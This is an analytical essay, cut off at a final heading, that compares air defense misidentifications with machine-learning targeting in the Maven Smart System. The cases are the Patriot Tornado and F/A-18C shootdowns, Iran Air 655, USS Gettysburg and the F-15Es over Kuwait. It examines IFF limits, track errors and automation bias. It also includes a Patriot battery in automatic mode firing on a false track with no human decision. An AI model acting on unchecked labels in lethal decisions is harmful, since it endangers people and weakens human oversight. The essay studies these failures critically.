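# What air defense misidentifications can teach about AI-fused targeting pictures

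## How a label becomes a target

Air defense crews find aircraft and missiles, decide which are hostile and shoot those down, working mostly from a screen. Each symbol on the screen stands for a track, a system's record of one detected object, with its position, motion and a label. Crews have acted on wrong labels and shot down both friendly military aircraft and airliners. Boards of inquiry have reconstructed several of these cases almost second by second.

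Armed forces now use machine learning to build a similar screen for targets on the ground. An AI-fused picture is a shared display of objects and targets. Machine-learning models produce it by detecting, matching and labelling data from many sources, such as satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Whole commands choose targets from the picture. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 air campaign against Iran.

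Air defense and AI-fused targeting both put a label between the evidence and the person who decides. Do shootdowns caused by a wrong track label therefore show how AI-fused targeting will fail?

At least one of the people behind Maven draws the opposite lesson from this kind of accident. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on the program, retells her interview with a team member who in 2011 had witnessed a fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied people. "An algorithm would never have taken that shot," he told her, since it could have recognized patterns that the humans missed. He may be right about that shot, but machines have been part of this kind of error for a long time. When a US Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet in 2003, the battery's computer had classified the jet as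 an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself.

### One object on an air defense screen

Suppose an aircraft is flying toward a missile battery. The battery's radar sends out pulses, and a processor declares a detection whenever an echo rises above a set threshold. A low threshold lets in birds, ground clutter and noise, but a high one misses small or distant aircraft.

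A single detection is only a point, so the tracking software compares it with later ones and opens a track if they fit the path of one moving object. It then predicts where the object should be at the next look and assigns the best-fitting detection to the track. Errors can enter here, before the object is identified. When two aircraft cross, the software may swap their tracks, giving each the other's label. If two radars place one aircraft at slightly different points, the network may display two aircraft. Interference can also produce a run of detections that resembles a path, which creates a false track for an object that is not there.

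The software next classifies the track as an aircraft, a missile or another kind of object. It does this by comparing the track's speed, altitude and angle of descent with stored profiles. These profiles overlap, so a jet descending fast toward the battery can match the profile of a missile for a while.

Identification is the separate step of deciding whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Crews and software use radio queries, flight plans, agreed air corridors, where the track first appeared and reports from neighboring units. NATO forces also use intermediate labels such as "assumed friend" and "suspect", because the evidence is often inconclusive.

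In practice, classifying an object can also settle its identification without anyone noticing. Once the screen shows a missile coming at the battery, the crew has little reason to ask whose it is, since a missile has no friendly pilot aboard.

Rules of engagement, the orders that say when a unit may fire, then turn labels into permissions. US air defenders work under one of three weapons control statuses:

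- Under "weapons hold" a unit fires only in self-defense or on a direct order.
- Under "weapons tight" it fires only at tracks that it has positively identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything that it has not positively identified as friendly.

So an "unknown" label protects an aircraft from being fired on under the second status but not under the third. A track labelled as an anti-radiation missile can trigger the self-defense exception under any of the three.

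The last step is the firing decision. A crew member, or the system itself in an automatic mode, fires a missile, often with only seconds or a few minutes left to act. By then the crew is applying a rule for responding to a type of symbol rather than weighing the radar echoes behind it.

### What a radio reply can show

The most direct evidence of identity is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. Military modes, unlike civilian ones, encrypt both the query and the reply with keys that change regularly. A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would need the right equipment and the current keys to produce one.

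Silence is much weaker evidence than a reply. A hostile aircraft does not reply, but a friendly one may also fail to reply because its transponder is broken, its encryption keys are outdated, or its antenna is blocked by the airframe during a turn. A fault in the battery's own interrogator can make every friendly aircraft in range appear silent. An airliner has no military transponder, so it cannot answer an encrypted query.

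Suppose 100 aircraft pass a battery, 98 friendly and two hostile, and friendly transponders answer correctly 95 percent of the time. About five friendly aircraft will fail to reply, and so will both hostile ones, so about five of the seven silent tracks will be friendly. The exact share depends on the numbers, but when friendly aircraft heavily outnumber hostile ones, as they do when one side controls the air, most silent tracks will be friendly even if the transponders are quite reliable.

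Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) identifies only friends. "No reply" tells an operator the result of a radio exchange, but "suspect" is somebody's conclusion, and the display may not show what it is based on.

### One object in Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to run machine learning on drone footage. Google was an early partner but left after employees protested, and Palantir, a US data-integration company, became the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System, which news reports tend to conflate. Maven is the whole program, including its models for recognizing targets in images, and the Maven Smart System is the software platform that takes in those models' output along with much else.

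How much other data Maven combines depends on the year and on who is counting. CSIS, citing Manson's reporting, says US Central Command's version had 179 distinct data sources in 2024, and adds that industry sources say the number has since grown significantly. GZERO Media (2026), also relying on Manson, puts the current number at more than 179. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a figure of "more than 150", based on Palantir's public demonstrations, and lists satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, signals intelligence and geolocation data. Maven also takes in text, which officials put at about 6 million pages a day, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

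Suppose a satellite photographs a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a warehouse, and a learned detector processes the image. An older air defense classifier compares speed and altitude with profiles that somebody wrote down. A learned detector derives its own criteria from labelled examples, and Maven's was given millions of them, according to Tom's Hardware. This type of detector typically outputs a box around some pixels, a class name such as "launcher" and a score. On Maven's screen, a yellow box marks a potential target, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Kraus notes that more than half of the detections were wrong in the early deployment in Somalia, though that figure is too old to be a good guide to the models now in service.

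The launcher may leave other traces. A receiver picks up a radio signal from roughly the same spot, a drone films a truck of similar length an hour later, and an old database entry lists the warehouse as an ammunition store. The system must determine whether these records all describe the same object. A radar tracker does this when it assigns detections to tracks, but its detections are all of one kind and seconds apart. Here the records differ in type, precision and age, and a wrong match attributes evidence about one object to another. CSIS describes the result, a single map that fuses the available sources, but not how the software decides that two records belong together. Outside systems also supply some of the labels. Palantir has shown Maven taking in detections from another company's AI system, and other AI tools on the platform then analyzing them.

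Identification is harder on the ground than in the air. Friendly units can report their own positions, which partly substitutes for IFF, but enemy launchers, farmers' trucks and schools don't identify themselves. Militaries have to work out whose an object is and whether it is civilian from its surroundings, its signals or stored records, which go out of date.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026 killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare cites a preliminary assessment by Central Command that US intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. AI's role is disputed. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, but Bloomberg reported that Central Command staff had relied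 too heavily on Maven's AI. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, rejects Bloomberg's account in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. If the preliminary assessment is correct, the wrong identification was in the records before any model used them.

The platform turns a labelled object into a target nomination, a proposal to strike. Klare writes that commanders can list targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. In the Pentagon demonstrations CSIS describes, the user then selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all in one interface.

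Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report that Newsmax published as *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense institute RUSI, similarly describes algorithms that do separate jobs within the targeting process, such as fusing intelligence, classifying objects and estimating collateral damage, and do not turn raw data into a finished, approved target. But it also says that the degree of human oversight over these functions in Iran remains unclear.

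In Manson's book, an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media adds that he could see little of why the algorithm had flagged each object. The story shows how a model's output can get human approval early on, which everyone who handles the target afterwards may mistake for a check. The officer was accepting potential targets, not ordering strikes, so the story does not show that anyone fired on the basis of the algorithm's output alone.

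### Where the language models sit

Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, work with the output of the image detectors. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that they can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, and that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and draft courses of action. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites sources who say that officials fed Maven's visual data into language models for tasks that included identifying potential targets. One source says that officials often used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. A commander who reads such a brief may be relying on one model to label an object in an image and another to write the sentence about it.

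The language model that does this work has changed, but accounts conflict about when. Anthropic's Claude was the first on these classified networks. After the company refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk and ordered its removal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said in September 2026 that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources, several of them anonymous, said Claude was still in use for operations against Iran about three weeks later. Sankar said in October that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had taken over with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael and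 Sankar both have reasons to describe a smooth change, so the date remains uncertain. Whenever it happened, any error rates measured with the old model can't be assumed to hold for the new one.

### Status and capacity

Maven has moved past the experimental stage. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own budget line, by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. Eight days before that deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as ordered but not completed. Under an October 1 agreement, the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands. An earlier license had covered only certain units on one classified network. Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting work, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*. The newest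 plan to adopt it is the Coast Guard's, from November, as Harper (2026) reported in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. NATO has had its own version since 2025.

The figures for how many targets Maven can handle count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 267 in one day | "Points of interest" that a US corps passed to Ukraine on its record day | Manson, via Kraus |
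| About 1,000 a day | Targets the system could process before language models | Manson, via GZERO Media |
| 5,000 a day | Targets it could process with them | Manson, via GZERO Media |
| 1,000 an hour | Targeting recommendations | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, via The Register and Tom's Hardware |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck at the start of the Iran war | CSIS |
| More than 2,000 in 96 hours | Targets identified and bombed in Iran | Defense officials, via Terrill |
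| 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, via Harper |

Manson's figure of 5,000 is the most usable estimate of daily capacity. CSIS cites a fivefold gain in speed from language models, which is consistent with that figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because the claim comes from an anonymous official in Manson's book. At Whitworth's rate, the system would produce 24,000 recommendations a day if it ran continuously, so either it reaches that rate only in short bursts or a "recommendation" is something smaller than a target.

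Actual strikes ran far below either number. The 38-day total averages about 340 a day, roughly a fifteenth of what Manson reports the system could process. Munitions, aircraft, review or a shortage of worthwhile targets held the pace down, not the production of candidates. None of these figures shows how many labels were right.

### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Military staffs distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting is the planned selection, checking and approval of targets before a strike, and it suits fixed targets such as bridges, bunkers and headquarters. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become important, too late for that process, such as a launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Maven supports both. Palantir lists deliberate planning among its baseline functions, while the demonstrations that CSIS describes, in which a detection is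 followed by a choice of nearby strike assets, look more like dynamic targeting. An air defense crew's work is close to dynamic targeting at its fastest, so findings about crews apply more easily to dynamic targeting than to deliberate targeting.

### What the analogy has to show

In an argument from analogy, we infer that what happened in a case we understand will happen in one we do not, because the two have something in common. Surface likeness is not enough to support this inference. Maven and a Patriot console both show colored symbols on a map, but that alone is no reason to expect what happened with Patriot to happen with Maven.

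The analogy between air defense and AI-fused targeting holds only if the steps that led from a wrong label to a shot also exist in the new setting. One plausible shared step is that the label is passed on without its evidence, so the people who receive it act on a conclusion they cannot check. The analogy also fails if a difference between the settings keeps these steps from leading to a shot. For example, if crews fired on wrong labels only because they had seconds to decide, a staff with two days to examine a bunker should catch the same mistake, so the analogy would not hold for bunkers.

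AI-fused targeting differs from air defense in four ways that are large enough to matter. Its classifiers learn their own criteria and report a confidence that is hard to interpret. The picture has over 100,000 users, while a battery has a handful. Deliberate targeting is slower, and the enemy tries to fool the models. These differences may not all weaken the argument. For example, having more users could help people spot an error or lead more of them to repeat it.

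Inquiries into shootdowns can show how a wrong label got through, but not how often wrong labels occur or how often someone catches them in time, because a caught error rarely leads to an inquiry. So however closely the shootdowns resemble AI-fused targeting, they can support claims about how it will fail but not how often.

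## What the shootdown inquiries found

Two of the best-documented misidentifications involve US Army Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They most closely match the worry about AI-fused targeting because in both, software displayed a missile symbol where there was no missile, and trained people acted on it. Three other shootdowns, from 1988, 2024 and 2026, help test whether the same things go wrong with other equipment and crews.

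### The Tornado, March 22, 2003

Two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait after a night mission over Iraq. The second jet, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men aboard. An RAF Board of Inquiry worked alongside US Army investigators and had the flight recorder, the wreckage and witnesses from both countries. Its findings are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

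The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire on one in self-defense, so they fired.

Patriot recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria in its computer were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending toward its base met these criteria, and the computer applied them correctly. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

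Broad criteria give the battery extra protection because they also catch missiles that nobody expected the enemy to have, but they put passing pilots at greater risk.

The IFF query was also a weaker check than it looked. The track already counted as a missile partly because it gave no IFF reply, so when the crew queried it and got no reply, that added no independent evidence.

The Board found IFF problems in both the battery and the Tornado. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted query, worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's ground crew had tested Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Still, the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the aircraft's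 IFF system had a fault, most likely a power supply failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

The missing Mode 1 codes may have mattered less than their place in the Board's list suggests. The Board says their absence made the accident more likely, which is true if part of the transponder was still working. But if the power failure had disabled all of it, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The Board is more definite about Mode 4, saying that a reply in that mode would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

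Procedures existed for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. The Tornado's crew did not know, and they followed the published speeds and heights for a return to base. Those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries stood or which way their missiles pointed.

The battery also had little outside information because its communications suite was still in transit from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The Board thought a better understanding of the wider air picture would probably have made the crew more likely to recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The poor connection may also have been why the battery had trouble getting its Mode 1 codes, which would have given it another chance to catch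 the error.

The crew had about one minute to decide. The Board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew couldn't have known this, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and did not focus on recognizing false alarms. The Board described this crew as fully trained but named the training and the firing doctrine as contributory factors.

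US Central Command (CENTCOM) ran its own investigation and concluded that a failure in the Tornado's transponder led the Patriot system to misidentify the jet, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed existing procedures, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

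The British and American findings agree about the crew but imply different remedies. If the transponder caused the accident, the remedy is a better transponder. The RAF Board did ask for one, and the commander who reviewed its work also wanted a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff. But the Board's longer list of causes is more convincing, because a dead transponder explains only why the Tornado was silent, not why the software treated a silent, descending jet as a missile or why the rules then allowed a crew to fire on it without establishing whose it was.

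### Why Patriot crews trusted the system

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In 2004 the Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong with the system in Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the trust in the system to a decision about how much Patriot should do by itself.

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile defense system of the 1970s. Safeguard was built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where a computer could control the engagement with little risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Patriot works much lower down, in airspace full of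 aircraft, where it is far more likely to misclassify or misidentify a target.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic in the 1991 Gulf War because engagements with ballistic missiles, such as Iraq's Scuds, are too fast and complex for people to control each step. Hawley declines to discuss how well Patriot really did against the Scuds, but the Army came home very pleased with it. The Army then grew complacent and developed what Hawley calls unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. It cut operator training and put less experienced people in the crews.

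Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, usually refers to a lapse by an individual, but with Patriot it was closer to an instruction. Hawley says the crews in both 2003 fratricides did what the Army had trained them to do, and that the command climate and a widespread but inaccurate belief in the system's reliability reinforced that training. The RAF Board, which had no stake in Hawley's theories about automation, also found that crews learned to trust the system.

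Hawley does have a stake, because in 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about the path it was on. He reports that one of the lead technical specialists on the Army's inquiry told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq, a story that flatters him. But the British inquiry supports his factual account of the training.

Hawley also thinks that better training can help only to a limited extent. People are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and at understanding a situation well enough to step in at the one moment when it's wrong. The general who asked for the 2004 study described the job as a day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice, whatever the official policy about human control.

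After 2003 the Army accepted that the system is not always right. It added oversight to engagement decisions, included incidents like those in Iraq in its training, and taught operators how to question a track's classification. Hawley complains that the Army did not lengthen the training by much.

### The F/A-18C, April 2, 2003

Eleven days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, including these two fratricides.

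Three accounts of why the shootdown happened differ on what the track was. Central Command concluded that the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Two batteries and their command center all reported a missile, and each grew more confident because the others were reporting one too.

According to Hawley, commanders wanted a second check before any missile launch after the Tornado shootdown, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

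On April 2 the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley describes a false track, which the Army later put down to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement at the battalion's command center, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired when it came to ready.

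The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to steer into its target in the last moments of flight. It flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18C, which happened to be nearby. Hawley has never believed the crew knew for certain they had engaged a jet.

Theodore Postol, a physicist and weapons analyst at MIT, suggests in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that such tracks could arise when two similar radars, working in the same mode, track the same aircraft.

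A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to come back. If a second radar's pulse also bounces off the aircraft, the first radar can receive that echo and mistake it for a late reply to its own pulse. The extra path that the radar infers is

*dL = c dt + dR*

where *c* is the speed of light, *dt* is the difference in timing between the two radars' pulses and *dR* is the difference in the distances that the pulses travel. Because a radar halves the round trip to get the range, it places a second, nonexistent object at a distance of *dL*/2 behind the real one.

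In Postol's example, a pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late. Light covers 30 kilometers in that time, so the ghost appears 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. It also appears higher, because the radar places it at the same upward angle but farther away. For an aircraft 9 kilometers up and 20 kilometers from the radar, the ghost would be nearly 16 kilometers up. Postol argues that at certain aircraft altitudes and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as Iraq's Al Samoud.

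| | Central Command | Hawley | Postol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the track was | The F/A-18C itself | Nothing real: a false track from radar interference | A displaced echo of a real aircraft |
| Why the system fired | Three units took it for a missile and reinforced one another | An order to ready the launchers set off automatic fire | Not explained |
| How the missile came to hit the jet | The jet was its target | Its seeker found the jet when there was no missile to find | Not explained |

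Postol's idea fits Hawley's account better than Central Command's. A ghost echo is one kind of interference, and a ghost is a false track, so Postol may be describing how Hawley's false track arose. He rightly calls his explanation an informed guess. His slides use estimated battery positions to show that the geometry can work, but they do not single out the F/A-18C and include no recorded radar data from the night it was lost.

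Central Command's account conflicts with the other two. An IFF query aimed at the track could have gotten a friendly reply if the track was the jet. But if it was a ghost many kilometers from any aircraft, no reply could have come from that position, however well White's transponder was working, and the crew would have gotten no reply, just as they expected from a missile.

Central Command had access to the evidence and the witnesses. Hawley was writing from memory 14 years later, but he had spoken with the officer who led the Army's inquiry and with one of its senior technical specialists. His account also explains how a battery came to fire despite a procedure that commanders had introduced to prevent it, which misclassification does not explain. The origin of the track remains unsettled. Hawley's story about the launcher order is the better-supported part of his account, and it could be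 true whichever explanation of the track is right.

It is also a different kind of mistake from that of the crew that shot down the Tornado, who knew they were firing but were wrong about the target. By Hawley's account, the tactical director was wrong about what his own system would do next. The standby procedure had quietly changed the effect of "ready". A battery in semi-automatic mode would only have become ready to fire, but in automatic mode it fired.

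The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement, and he had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the evidence looks sufficient to people who already know that the missile was about to hit a friendly jet. The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, responded by barring the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. This would have made further mistakes less likely, but it also left Patriot close to useless against ballistic missiles, since there is often too little time to ask for permission. The rule was not tested against ballistic missiles because no more Iraqi missiles came.

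### Iran Air 655, July 3, 1988

In the Patriot cases, the crews acted on wrong information from their screens. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes had largely correct data but still shot down an airliner.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for military aircraft, on a short scheduled flight to Dubai. The Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats. About seven minutes after takeoff, two of its missiles destroyed the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter coming in to attack.

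The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking, display and weapons control, had recorded its data. So the Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare what the system had measured with what the crew had told one another.

According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit. It was flying inside an established air corridor at the speed of an ordinary airliner. But in the last minutes, members of the ship's crew reported that it was descending and speeding up toward the ship. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude as it changed, so he depended on others to read it out.

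The error in the IFF evidence was similar. The system recorded only civilian-mode replies, but an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the operator had probably left his IFF query window over Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew on, and had attributed to the airliner a genuine reply from a military aircraft on the ground there.

After that, the F-14 label seems to have shaped how the crew read the numbers. The investigators used the term "scenario fulfillment" to describe how crew members under stress unintentionally distorted the data to fit what they expected. The crew also sent radio warnings on the distress frequencies and took the lack of an answer as another bad sign. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby American frigate that had been tracking the same aircraft, had judged that it was not a threat.

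Some analysts have suggested that a reused track number added to the confusion. The data network had given the airliner a new number and assigned its old one to a distant military aircraft that was descending. Anyone on the Vincennes who asked for the old number would have received the military aircraft's figures. This would explain the false reports of a descent better than stress alone does, but it's a reconstruction made well after the official inquiry.

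On either explanation, Iran Air 655 shows that the lesson of the Patriot cases, to trust the machine less, does not always apply. A Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if it had doubted its screen, but the Vincennes crew would probably have spared the airliner if they had checked their screens again and believed them. They needed somebody to compare the spoken report with the recorded altitude, and nobody did so in the few minutes they had left during a gun battle.

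### USS Gettysburg, December 22, 2024

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, was in charge of air defense for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded sooner than expected with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Early in the morning, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the carrier's returning F/A-18 Super Hornets.

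The first jet fired on was a two-seater that had been refueling others in the air. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation to describe how the crew watched the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, a second jet's crew saw another missile turn toward them and tried to outrun it, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

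The ship's crew thought they were firing at Houthi cruise missiles. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had also mistaken an aircraft for a missile.

The Gettysburg's trouble had built up over weeks. Its IFF system failed intermittently. Sometimes it displayed old data, sometimes it did not show replies in Mode 5, the newer encrypted military mode, and sometimes it failed to match replies to tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. When that matching fails, a friendly jet can reply correctly without the reply appearing with the jet's symbol on the display. The Tornado had probably been unable to reply, whereas the Gettysburg had trouble receiving, displaying and matching replies.

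Link 16 was also failing. Ships and aircraft use this data network to share tracks, and friendly aircraft report their own positions on it. According to Air Force Times, it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 on the evening before the shootdown. So the two main ways for a jet to show up as friendly were unreliable, and the pilots could fix neither because both faults were on the ship or the network.

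Other things went wrong in the last hours. Commanders had reassigned some strike aircraft to defend against the incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Some radio messages went unacknowledged. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems. People on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The two jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

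The Washington Times (2025) reports that the shift in the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights, also changed while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. An operator who believes this will be suspicious of a track without a friendly reply, but one who sees the same screen and knows that the equipment has been dropping replies for weeks will infer very little from it.

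Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They blamed the captain most, finding his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information he had. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025.

The shooting was also hard to stop. A military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile, and someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." But the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the strike group, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

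The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), is much shorter. It names three contributing factors: too little training together, a crew that did not challenge its leaders forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the strike group. The training point is well supported, as the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But the summary does not mention the equipment, which is a serious omission because a senior officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF problem had turned up "across the board" and not just on cruisers. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. A crew that trained together more often might have coped better with a faulty IFF display, but training alone would not have fixed the fault on other ships.

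The captain's share of the blame is harder to assess. Hawley's objection about hindsight could apply to him too, and parts of the published investigation are blacked out. But the IFF failures were frequent and several operators on the ship knew of them, so the captain only needed to learn about an existing problem, not foresee a new one. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted partial responsibility and said he had failed to assess how much risk had accumulated in the group.

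### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2, 2026

In the most recent and least understood case, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the third morning of the US war with Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived.

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defenses had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. Press reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter rather than the ground battery, perhaps another Patriot, that the statement seemed to describe. Two days after the statement, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed US official said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti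 F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. CENTCOM would not comment on either report while its investigation was open.

The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz, also following the Journal, reports that an Iranian drone had just hit a US operations center at a Kuwaiti port and killed six American soldiers. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert, and the sky was crowded. Investigators were looking at whether the IFF systems had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the Americans' planned routes and whether the two sides could talk to each other. Jamming and the large number of radar signals may have disrupted communications.

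IFF alone would not explain the shots. The Aviationist points out that a missing reply does not justify firing, and that standard Western procedure is for a pilot to identify an aircraft by sight if nothing else identifies it. The F/A-18 pilot may have been close enough to do so. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) examines a video, apparently genuine but unconfirmed, that shows the F/A-18 and an F-15E close together.

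A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he could not see how anyone would make this mistake. His best explanation, which he found barely plausible for three aircraft in a row, was that a ground controller had wrongly directed the pilot onto the jets and the pilot then saw what he expected to see. TWZ also mentions the possibility that the pilot acted deliberately, which would mean the case was not a misidentification, but finds this hard to believe.

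However, pilots can misidentify aircraft even when they can see them. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots visually checked two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and then shot them down, killing 26 people. Misidentification at close range therefore has a precedent, but we can't infer from it what happened over Kuwait.

Seven months later, no official explanation is public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire and gives no cause. In late September, the journalist Fernando Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that public information had still not fully explained the misidentification. The case shows that allied forces with Western equipment can still shoot each other down in 2026, but until an inquiry reports,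 it can't support any particular theory of why.

### The causes compared

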